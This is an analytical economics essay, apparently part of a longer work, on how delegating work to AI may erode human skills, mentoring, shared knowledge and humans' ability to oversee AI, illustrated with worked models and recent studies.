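The factor (m/h)^Δ is the gain from machines doing those tasks better. The middle factor is also a gain, because the best experts now need fewer novices, and the novices they no longer hire go to less skilled experts, who can then start producing. The last factor equals one at first and then shrinks, because novices who learned from weaker mentors become weaker mentors themselves, and the loss compounds.

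The table applies the formula to the illustrative values Ide uses in his graphs (N = 2.7, I = 1, m/h = 2, θ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5). He did not estimate them from data.

| Generations after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | −0.2% |
| 4 | −16% |

Ide's discount factor suggests that each period in the model lasts about ten years. If so, output would stay above its old path for nearly three decades. Every novice has a job throughout, so a count of junior posts would show no change. The damage comes entirely from changes in who trains whom. In capital terms, society invests less in the next generation's skill than it would have done, although nobody in the model forgets anything.

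The best experts automate too much because nobody pays them the full value of the training they give. A novice would gladly pay to learn from a top expert, but she has no savings and cannot borrow against skill that a lender can neither verify nor repossess. The most she can do is work for free. A training place with a top expert is therefore worth more to society than the expert can collect for it, so its shadow price is again higher than its market price. Ide shows that automation can reduce total welfare as a result, if society gives enough weight to the future.

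The result depends on how experts use the time that machines save. If automation lets them run more projects, the best experts could train more novices than before, and growth would rise. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also raises growth in the model. Some evidence supports the assumption that novices learn by working near experts. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues, who found that younger engineers at a large company received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. But AI does not teach novices in Ide's baseline model, whereas the call-centre agents who stayed faster during outages seem to have learned from an AI system.

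### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

No one has yet tracked whether AI is moving newcomers towards weaker mentors, as Ide's model predicts. The available data show whether young people find work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month from ADP, a payroll company. They divide occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. (The 13% and 16% in earlier versions of the paper come from a different calculation.)

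Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people use AI more as an aid, employment was flat or rising. If AI is the cause, most of the current loss is a lack of investment in new workers, since firms are keeping the people who know the work but training fewer successors.

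Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI is the cause. When they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18% to 9%. This control might remove the effect of another shock to educated workers, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what formal education teaches. The most exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, and part of their later decline reversed that boom. But by November 2022 they were back at about their earlier relative position, and the gap kept growing.

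The ADP data may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the ADP sample grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points and could have been zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeded 20 points in both, and differ most in education, health and public administration.

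Government records linking employers and employees give some independent support. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) finds that employment of early-career workers fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, again mainly because of fewer hires. Tucker estimates that up to a quarter of the relative decline may have come from changes in monetary policy. The economists Rodgers and Kassens put more weight on a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their staff and recruit few others. CIO Dive reports that they see AI as mattering in a "narrow, early and age-specific way".

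Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They compared this group in the summer of 2026 with the same group in the previous four summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The result held when they added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This matters because a Federal Reserve summary, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, attributes the drop in employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, and the official unemployment rate can miss such people.

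Both sets of findings could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a shop manager still counts as employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. That is reassuring for the graduates' welfare, but the supply of experienced programmers in 2040 depends on how many people enter the occupation and what they learn there.

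The number of experts responds slowly to a fall in hiring, so a count of experienced staff could look healthy for years after a cut. Suppose a profession takes in 100 people a year, who become senior after 15 years and retire 25 years later. It will have 2,500 senior members. If it cuts its intake to 80, it will still have 2,500 after 15 years. It will have 2,300 after 25 years, and the number will not fall to 2,000 until 40 years after the cut.

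### What organisation capital measures

Economists already estimate a money value for some institutional knowledge, which they call organisation capital. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel (2009), in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth*, treat spending on it as investment. They include fees paid to management consultants and a fifth of managers' pay, on the assumption that managers spend about a fifth of their time improving how the firm works. Each year they write off part of the old stock and add the new spending:

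Rₜ = (1 − δ)·Rₜ₋₁ + Nₜ

R is the stock, N is the year's spending after inflation, and δ is the depreciation rate. They set δ at 40% a year, midway between their rates of 20% for research and 60% for brands. This is close to Benkard's 39%, but that is weak confirmation, since Benkard's estimate comes from one airliner model and theirs is an assumption for the whole economy.

The method is useful because it draws on figures that firms and statistical offices already collect and treats reorganising a firm as an investment, as a good manager would. But like the cost-based measure of human capital, it tracks spending, whereas organisational forgetting depends on what the firm's people do. It therefore assigns the same depreciation rate to a hospital that rehearses every month for the failure of its AI system and to one that never rehearses.

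Delegation to AI could even raise the estimate. Suppose a firm spends £1 million a year on organisation capital, so its stock has settled at £2.5 million. It then pays consultants an extra £500,000 to rebuild its work around AI, and they abolish the weekly case review where junior staff learned from senior ones. At the end of the year the stock is 0.6 × 2.5 + 1.5 = £3 million, a rise of 20%. The new arrangement may well be worth the money, but the estimate includes no deduction for the lost learning. Dismissing half the firm's managers would lower the estimate, because a fifth of their pay counts as investment, but dismissing its trainees would have no effect.

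### The capability debt argument

Rohde argues that firms replacing staff with AI are building up "capability debt" by keeping output up at the expense of the skills, review and apprenticeships that reliable work depends on. In this account, managers see AI produce plausible work and wrongly conclude that it has replaced the underlying capability, a mistake Rohde calls "masking". They then hire less and rely more on outside suppliers. Checking becomes a burden, tacit knowledge disappears and fewer juniors learn the trade, a loss of capability Rohde calls "erosion". When many firms do the same, the whole economy becomes more fragile. Managers can make these decisions in good faith, because a hiring freeze saves money this quarter, while the shortage of experienced staff comes years later and is hard to trace to any one decision.

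*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* synthesises other research and contains no new data. Its evidence is strongest for the incentives and for the decline in junior hiring, though the causes of that decline are disputed. Its evidence that AI only appears to replace human work is older. Rohde relies on a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence on whether a manager who trusts them today is mistaken.

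Better AI weakens the masking argument but not necessarily the erosion argument. If a system can do the work, managers are right that it has replaced their staff for ordinary purposes, and they have more reason to stop training people. But the firm still loses the knowledge it would need if the system failed or the supplier withdrew it. How much that matters depends on how well another system could fill the gap. Rohde accepts that AI can complement skilled staff, especially in teams that already have good engineering practices and keep people reviewing the work. Rohde's main objection is to using such results to justify cutting staff and training.

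"Debt" is a vivid name for the problem but an awkward accounting term, because a debt is owed to somebody. A firm that has let its knowledge decay usually owes nobody anything, and may never need to restore that knowledge. Most of what Rohde describes is depreciation of existing capability and a lack of investment in new capability. An accountant who wrote down the asset and also recorded a debt for the cost of rebuilding it would count the same loss twice. Recording a liability makes sense only where an organisation has promised to maintain a capability, as when a hospital must keep treating patients if its computers fail. If its staff can no longer do that, the hospital can't avoid the cost of retraining them.

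Rohde also suggests that firms ask whether AI is increasing or decreasing the number of people who understand their systems. That number would be more useful than a total for capability debt, because a firm could check it by asking staff to explain a past decision or repair a fault without help. Such a check could have revealed the problem at AccComp, the accounting firm that had to relearn fixed asset accounting, before the firm dropped its software.

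## When can AI capital make up for lost human capacity?

Whether losing a skill makes a firm or a society poorer depends on how much of the skill's work AI can do, and there is a strong case that AI can do nearly all of it. Few people in rich countries can spin yarn or shoe a horse, and hardly anyone misses these skills. Keeping up an old skill also takes time that people could spend on something more useful. Delegating part of a job can even make the rest more valuable, as the economists Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement*. As software took over the filing and basic arithmetic of American accounting clerks, their employment fell by 32% over about forty years but their wages rose by 39%, because the remaining work took more expertise.

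The full argument for not worrying has four steps:

1. Societies have dropped many skills without lasting harm.
2. AI now often does the delegated work better than experts do.
3. The AI that a society gains is therefore worth more than the skill it loses, so its inclusive wealth rises.
4. If inclusive wealth rises, the loss of skill does no harm that matters.

History supports the claim about dropped skills. New kinds of expertise have kept appearing, and about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But Autor and Thompson note that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills have lost their value. Factories wiped out handloom weavers' workshops quite rapidly after 1815, and it took five decades for working-class living standards to start rising.

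The weavers' case is also reassuring because people still knew how to build and repair looms, and anyone could see whether the cloth was bad. The same may not be true of AI. Autor and Thompson point out that earlier machines followed instructions that people had written, whereas AI learns from examples and usually can't explain what it has learned. A society could therefore come to depend on AI for work that nobody understands well enough to check or rebuild.

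AI often outperforms experts. In chess and Go, teams of people and machines briefly played better than either alone, until the machines improved so much that their human partners had nothing to add. But better performance may not mean greater wealth, because people use a skill for more than its main task. A doctor who reads scans may also notice that the software has started to fail, and she trains the next doctor. AI could read scans better than she does and still leave some of that other work undone.

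### Weak and strong sustainability

Environmental economists have long argued over a similar question: whether machines and know-how can make up for lost forests and fisheries. Under weak sustainability, one kind of capital can replace another, so a society only has to maintain the total. Under strong sustainability, some kinds have no adequate substitute, so a society has to maintain those separately. In *A Framework for the practical application*, Ekins, Simon and colleagues (2003) define critical natural capital as natural capital that performs an important environmental function for which manufactured capital can't substitute.

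They treat a function as critical if nothing can replace it, its loss would be irreversible, and losing it would risk "immoderate losses". The phrase comes from the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup, who argued in 1952 that society should accept moderate losses, even fairly likely ones, to avoid a small chance of immoderate ones.

Fixed asset accounting at AccComp fails all three tests, because the firm could have bought other software, its accountants relearned the job, and the damage was modest. A hospital's ability to treat emergencies without AI comes closer to passing, since retraining takes years and patients could die in the meantime. The strongest candidate is a society's ability to notice and correct failures in the AI systems that run its essential services. In each case the goal is to protect the function, and a society might be able to do that with far fewer skilled people than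 it has today.

Ekins and colleagues recommend assuming at first that capital is not substitutable, then relaxing that assumption where the evidence allows. If an accountant instead starts by assuming that everything is substitutable, she can't tell from her totals whether that assumption was right. The United Nations considers perfect substitution highly unlikely and a complete lack of it unlikely too.

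### An example with AI and oversight

A standard formula makes the role of substitution exact. Let A be AI capital, H human oversight and Y output:

Y = (0.5·A^r + 0.5·H^r)^(1/r)

The number r, which can't be greater than 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is higher when replacement is easier. Suppose A and H both start at 1, so output is also 1, and then AI capital doubles and oversight halves.

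If r = 0.5, the bracket is 0.5·√2 + 0.5·√0.5 ≈ 1.061, and squaring it gives 1.125. Output rises by about 12%. If r = −2, the bracket is 0.5·(1/4) + 0.5·4 = 2.125, and 2.125^(−1/2) ≈ 0.69, so output falls by about 31%. (At r = 0 the formula becomes Y = √(A·H).)

| r | Elasticity | Change in output | AI capital that would keep output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | +25% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +12.5% | 1.67 |
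| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1/2 | −20% | No amount is enough |
| −2 | 1/3 | −31% | No amount is enough |

With r = −2, output is always less than 1.42 times oversight (H), however much AI there is. Once H falls below about 0.71, no amount of AI can bring output back to 1, so oversight is then critical capital.

At the start of the example, one more unit of either input adds 0.5 to output, whatever the value of r. An accountant who valued the whole change at those prices would record a gain of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even in the case where output falls by a third. The theorem behind genuine saving applies to small changes, and this change is large. By the end, with r = −2, one unit of oversight adds as much output as 64 units of AI. The accountant would have to revise the prices as the inputs changed, or use a forecast that already included the coming scarcity of oversight.

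Nobody knows the right value of r. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a baseline elasticity of 2 between labour and AI capital, which corresponds to r = 0.5. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates both r = −1 and r = 0.8, using the same equal weights as here. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of the elasticity are for traditional capital, which is a weak guide to AI.

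*Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) argues that AI capacity complements the human reviewers who ship its output, meaning that more AI makes an additional reviewer more productive. In the formula above, this is true for every r below 1, including values at which output rises as oversight halves. So complementarity in this sense doesn't determine whether AI can make up for lost oversight.

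The value of r could also vary from year to year. Suppose it is 0.5 in ordinary years and −2 when the AI fails badly. Average output would then be higher after the change unless more than 28% of years were bad. This favors the optimist, but it depends on the worst case being a temporary 31% fall in output. The argument for treating oversight as critical is based on failures that are much worse or permanent.

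### AI systems that make the same mistakes

If a second AI system could check the first, people might not need to. This works best when the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

joint error = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares each model accepts by itself, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With shares of 10% and 5%, the joint error is 0.5% if the errors are independent, and 5% if the other model makes all of the more accurate model's errors too.

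Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When they read verdicts from the models' internal activity, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. With these correlations, switching to another family in the example would lower the joint error only from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the tests, switching lowered the joint error from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

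Adding more AI checkers has the same problem, because their errors tend to be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. However, the test counted whichever answer most of 100 people had chosen as correct, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

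A person can therefore be a useful second check even if she is less accurate than an AI. Suppose the first model accepts 5% of false claims. If a second model accepts 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the first model's, 2.9% of false claims get past both. With a person who accepts 30% as the second check, only 1.5% get past both if her errors are independent of the model's. A correlation of about 0.14 would remove her advantage. Such a correlation can easily arise when people see the AI's answer first, as with the radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions.

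A panel of AI checkers can be useful even when its members' errors overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The rate at which two models both err also can't exceed the error rate of the better one, so it must eventually fall if models keep improving. If the best model accepted one false claim in a thousand, a human checker could catch at most one more per thousand.

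But the errors that remain may be harder for other models to find. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models make more similar errors. A reviewer whose mistakes differ from the AI's would then catch fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be errors that no other checker could find.

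### Losing access to the AI

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government directive to prevent foreign nationals from using them (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). It restored access around 1 July (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable widely only in the week of the shutdown, so hardly anyone could have lost a skill by relying on it. The episode is better evidence that a government can remove a model within a day than of what happens to people who depend on one.

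Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 is a little more informative. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses a study of software developers during the ban and says the results fit with experiments in which AI did not always help junior developers and sometimes hindered them. But the ban was short, ChatGPT was only a few months old, some developers had not been using it, and others could get around the restriction. A similar ban after ten years of heavy use could have very different effects.

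A price rise can do some of the same damage as a ban to a country that rents its AI from abroad. Dasgupta observes that an oil-importing country's productive base shrinks as the world price of oil rises, even if nothing changes inside the country. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* similarly treats AI in developing economies as an input that firms buy from the international market each period.

A backup AI supplier is usually cheaper than keeping staff who can work without AI, and a firm can also keep an open-weight model on its own computers. Such a backup is probably enough for most work, but a power cut, a cyberattack or a law that covers every supplier could disable it along with the main system. Somebody also has to know the work well enough to tell whether the backup is doing it properly.

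### When a few suppliers own the AI

Skills belong to the people who have them, so this form of wealth is widely spread. AI capital could end up belonging to a tiny part of the population, as Autor and Thompson fear. Who owns the capital matters even for an account based only on well-being, because Dasgupta's shadow prices can reflect who holds an asset. Other things equal, an asset is worth more if its owner is needy than if its owner is well off. A society that replaced £1 billion of skill spread over many workers with £1.1 billion of AI owned by ten people could therefore be poorer at shadow prices.

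If staff can still do a job without AI, their skill also limits what a supplier can charge, so it saves the firm money even in years when nobody uses it. Suppose a firm pays £400,000 a year for AI to do a job that its own staff could do for £1 million. While they can still do it, the supplier can't raise the fee above £1 million without losing the customer. If the staff have forgotten how and there is no other supplier, the firm would pay up to £1 million plus the cost of rebuilding the team.

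Competition between suppliers would also keep the fee down, probably at lower cost. For the wider problem, Autor and Thompson propose "Universal Basic Capital", which would give everyone a substantial ownership stake from birth. They want the shares to carry governance rights as well as income, and expect broad ownership to take several decades. Such a scheme could replace lost wages and give people some influence, but it would not by itself help them judge whether the AI they partly owned was working properly.

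### Judging whether AI serves people

Autor and Thompson write that someone must decide which problems AI should solve and which values it should optimise for. For the Riemann proof, people had already vetted an exact statement of the goal, but no such statement exists for a good school or a fair court. An AI system that judges whether another is serving people well needs a standard, and people have to be able to tell whether that standard is right.

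Directing and checking an AI system's work may take less expertise than it seems. A patient knows whether her pain has stopped even though she couldn't perform the operation, and an AI system could explain her options and ask what she wants. That works for results people can observe fairly soon, but less well for a pension fund or a cancer screening programme, where a failure may stay hidden for decades. The explanation would then come from the system being checked, or from another that may miss the same problems.

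AI could also teach people what they need to know to judge its work. Learners who used AI for explanations generally did well in the trials, and Autor and Thompson see particular promise in simulators, which let people learn by doing without putting anyone at risk. But AI usually can't explain its own tacit knowledge, and an AI tutor can't help in an emergency if the outage that disabled the AI people relied on also disabled the tutor.

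### Keeping a skill in case people need it

Keeping a skill has an option value when people don't know whether they will need it and couldn't easily recover it. This is the benefit of being able to decide later, when they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, and Claude Henry did so independently in the same year. Option value requires both uncertainty and irreversibility, because people would lose nothing by giving up a skill they were certain never to need, and they could relearn an easily regained skill when they needed it.

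Suppose a hospital can keep a team that reads scans without AI. Maintaining the team's skills costs 8 in the first period and 20 in the second. There is a one in four chance that the AI has a serious fault, and the hospital learns whether it does at the start of the second period. The team's work is worth 80 if there is a fault and nothing otherwise.

If the hospital had to commit now to keeping the team for both periods, the expected result would be 0.25 × 80 − 8 − 20 = −8, so it would disband the team. But it can keep the team for one period and then decide. It would pay the 20 only if there was a fault, which gives 0.25 × (80 − 20) − 8 = +7, so it would keep the team. The ability to wait is worth 15, the difference between the two results.

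Now suppose the hospital can disband the team and retrain one later at a cost of R. The expected result is 0.25 × (80 − 20 − R), which exceeds 7 if R is below 32. Cheap retraining therefore favours letting the skill go, and good AI tutors could make retraining cheaper. If retraining takes longer than the emergency, R is effectively infinite. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a threshold beyond which lost capability cannot be recovered. If such a threshold exists, waiting to retrain would be a mistake.

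Option value doesn't justify keeping every skill. If the chance of a fault were below about 13%, the hospital would do better to disband the team now, even though it could wait. Refusing to delegate can also keep people from learning how an AI system fails, since they learn this partly by using it. The hospital in the example can learn about the AI and still fall back on its team, because it uses the AI while the team stays in practice.

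### Is self-government worth anything apart from its results?

Suppose none of these failures occurs. AI systems run the economy and government well, and people are healthy and comfortable but have lost all practical influence over what happens. If well-being depends only on consumption, including leisure and health care, an inclusive wealth account could rate this society as sustainable. Kulveit and colleagues would count this loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

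Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, value democracy only for its results. On this view, self-government matters because rulers who don't have to answer to people tend to treat them badly. The forecast should include that danger, which would raise the shadow price of anything that keeps people influential. Autor and Thompson fear that democracy might not last if most citizens were seen as claimants instead of contributors. But if an honest forecast included such risks and still showed people's lives going better, subtracting more for lost power would count the same harm twice. People already leave many decisions to judges and central bankers, often with good reason.

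The opposing view is that being at someone's mercy is bad even if no harm follows. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A comfortable population that could not remove or redirect its AI systems would be in a similar position. Even if its members had consented to the arrangement, their grandchildren would be born into it without having consented.

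An account could allow for this by including people's influence over their own lives in the measure of well-being. Dasgupta's idea of well-being is already broad enough to include a person's ability to pursue her own projects and purposes, and he regards skills as ends as well as means. But enough comfort could then outweigh any loss of influence. Someone who thinks of self-government as a right would reject that exchange and set a minimum level of self-government that no amount of other wealth can offset, as strong sustainability does for critical capital. The United Nations takes a compatible view of nature's intrinsic value. It says statisticians can't measure this value directly in money, and wants them to organise several kinds of information instead of producing a single figure.

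There is also a practical reason to keep self-government out of the total. Dasgupta expects reasonable people to disagree about shadow prices and notes that democracies settle such disagreements by voting. A population that had lost its influence could no longer do so, and someone else would choose the prices that made its society look sustainable.

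## When does the loss become hard to reverse?

Letting a skill go is a small mistake if people can regain it when they need it. But the loss can reinforce itself, because people who have lost some skill have more reason to delegate, and they get less practice when they do.

Suppose a doctor reads scans herself as long as she does it better than the AI. Her skill is 80 on some scale and the AI's is 70, so she reads every scan and stays in practice. Then a new model scores 85. She hands the work over, and after some years her skill has fallen to 50. If the hospital now goes back to the old model, she will keep delegating and stay out of practice, because that model's score of 70 is now higher than hers.

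This is hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its old state when the cause of a change is removed. The threshold in the example is a skill of 70. If the hospital had dropped the new model while she was at 75, she would have gone back to reading scans and recovered her skill. Even below the threshold, her loss is not permanent, because if the hospital had no AI at all, she would have to read scans again and would relearn.

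### The knowledge-collapse model

The most fully developed model of such a threshold concerns a community's shared knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, so a doctor who has noted every symptom may still be unable to treat the patient if she doesn't understand the disease.

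People gain knowledge about their own case and general knowledge through the same effort, but they benefit privately only from the first. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets her own system working again. If she also explains the bug on a public forum, she helps many other people but gains very little herself. General knowledge is largely a by-product of work that people do for other reasons. When AI gives good advice about their own case, people have much less reason to do this work, and the general knowledge it produced stops being created.

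The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

Xₜ₊₁ = [S² + (Xₜ + g·I·eₜ)⁻¹]⁻¹

X is the precision of what the community knows, which is one divided by the variance of its best estimate. e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, and g is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields. S² measures how much the world changes in a period, for example through new diseases or new financial products. If X is treated as a capital stock, g·I·e is investment and S² causes depreciation, because change makes existing knowledge obsolete even if nobody forgets anything.

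Each person chooses her effort by weighing its cost, e^α/α, against her own benefit. Let P(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1 be the chance that an estimate of precision z is close enough to be useful, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and let p(z) be the slope of P. If a decision is worth 1 when both kinds of knowledge are right and 0 otherwise, she chooses the e that satisfies

e^(α−1) = k·P(X)·p(y₀ + k·e + a)

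The right-hand side is her reward for a little more effort. She starts with precision y₀ about her own case, effort adds k·e, and the AI's advice adds a. The slope p falls as precision rises, because someone who already knows her case well gains little from knowing it slightly better. More accurate AI advice therefore reduces her effort, while having more general knowledge increases it.

### When knowledge collapses

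If a community's stock of knowledge, X, reaches zero, it stays there, because nobody can use what they would learn about their own case. Whether a small stock declines towards zero depends on α. Near zero, the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to X², while the effort people make is proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). The exponents are equal at α = 1.25. If α is 1.1, the effort people make is proportional to X⁵. Halving the stock then reduces the effort needed to a quarter but the effort people make to about a thirtieth, so the decline continues.

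When α is below 1.25 and the AI isn't too accurate, there are three steady states: zero, a high level of knowledge, and an unstable level between them that acts as the threshold. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the threshold until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and knowledge declines towards zero from any starting point.

The next table shows an invented case with α = 1.1, S² = 0.1, g = 1, k = 2, y₀ = 1 and I = 6,000. Without AI, the high steady state is 3.96 and the threshold is 1.14. At period 0 the community adopts AI with a = 0.1, above the roughly 0.044 at which the high steady state disappears.

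| Period | X if AI stays | X if AI is withdrawn at period 10 | X if AI is withdrawn at period 20 | Decisions right on both counts if AI stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 61% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 55% |
| 15 | 1.10 | 2.06 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 3.13 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 3.95 | 0.56 | 36% |

Before AI arrives, people get 65% of decisions right. AI improves on this for two periods, then the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. Withdrawing AI at period 10 leads to a full recovery. If it is withdrawn at period 20 instead, general knowledge is already below the threshold and keeps falling.

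Near the threshold, a small difference in the stock of general knowledge determines whether the community ends up with nearly 4 or nearly zero, so the shadow price of that knowledge could be extremely high.

The example is deliberately extreme. The AI raises people's chance of judging their own case correctly only from 68% to 71%, yet they cut their effort by 62%. With α = 1.2 and a community of 150, the high steady state is again about 4, but the threshold falls to about 0.006. Since 1/X can rise by at most S² per period, knowledge would take more than 1,600 periods to reach that threshold, however accurate the AI was. The model doesn't fix the length of a period, but even if it were a month, people would have over a century in which withdrawing AI would still work.

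If α is above 1.25, there is no trap, and any positive stock of general knowledge grows back towards the high steady state. More accurate AI still does damage, because it lowers that steady state, leaving less of the general knowledge that makes its advice useful.

### Why the best AI might be less accurate

More accurate AI directly improves decisions, with diminishing returns. It also reduces general knowledge, and each loss does more harm when less knowledge remains. Acemoglu and colleagues show, under a mild technical condition, that long-run welfare rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls this point a "sweet spot". It can be at zero accuracy, as in the example above, where any AI lowers long-run welfare.

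In very large communities with α below 1.25, the best accuracy approaches 1/α times the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a planner would therefore keep accuracy below that collapse point. But since 1/α is more than 0.8, the gap is less than 20% of the collapse accuracy, which is uncomfortably small when nobody knows where the collapse point is.

They propose suspending AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently adding noise to it to limit its accuracy. This works only if general knowledge is still above the threshold that applies without AI. The policy would also be hard to enforce. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) objects that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that an international limit would be difficult to define and verify. The paper prefers the model's other remedy, helping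 people share and combine what they learn. In the model, this always raises welfare and lowers the threshold.

### Do people cut their effort that much?

The condition α < 1.25 means that the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is above 4. If the reward for learning halved, people would cut their effort by more than 93%. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi consider it the most important unknown and expect it to vary widely. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, and many enjoy understanding their work, so they may keep learning even when AI answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic.

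The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers. Kallel and El Louadi cite research finding that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. This fits the model, but some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model's central mechanism fails if people usually do this.

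Collapse is also less likely if even a little effort adds much to general knowledge. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues make the contribution depend on e^β instead of e. When β is small, the contribution shrinks only slowly as effort falls towards zero. The critical value of α becomes 1 + β/4, so with β = 0.5 there is a trap only if α is below 1.125.

Fetzer argues in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that the model understates the danger, because markets pay well for predictions about particular people and poorly for checking and sharing what everyone needs to know. This is a reason to expect too little investment in general knowledge, but it does not show that the elasticity is above 4.

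### What if some people keep learning anyway?

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older experts who teach and maintain standards as their main activity. They don't do it for the private reward that AI takes away, so their contribution continues when everyone else's collapses. In the model, their contribution adds a constant to the stock each period, so zero is no longer a steady state.

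Removing the zero state does not necessarily remove the trap, since a low but positive state could take its place. In the example with α = 1.1, however, a very small constant contribution is enough to remove it. Before AI, the community added 2.6 to general knowledge each period. A group of experts who reliably added 0.03, about 1% of that, would do little to prevent the loss while the AI stayed, leaving the stock at only about 0.57, but knowledge would recover fully from any level once the AI was withdrawn.

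This assumes the experts have successors. If newcomers never learn the skill, or learn it from weaker mentors as in Ide's model, the constant would shrink as each generation retired.

### What if AI creates general knowledge itself?

In the basic model, AI advises individuals but adds nothing to the stock of shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an extension in which synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort, adds a fixed amount to that stock each period, as Robbins's experts do. Total collapse then becomes impossible, but more accurate personal advice still lowers both the lowest and the highest steady state.

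In another extension, better AI also helps people combine what they know, so the effective size of the community grows with accuracy as I₀ + exp(η·a). General knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes very accurate if η is below 1/(2(α − 1)), which is 5 when α = 1.1.

Kallel and El Louadi say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI creates no general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist. They add that AI can help people make private insights public, for example by helping a doctor write up an unusual case, which would raise g.

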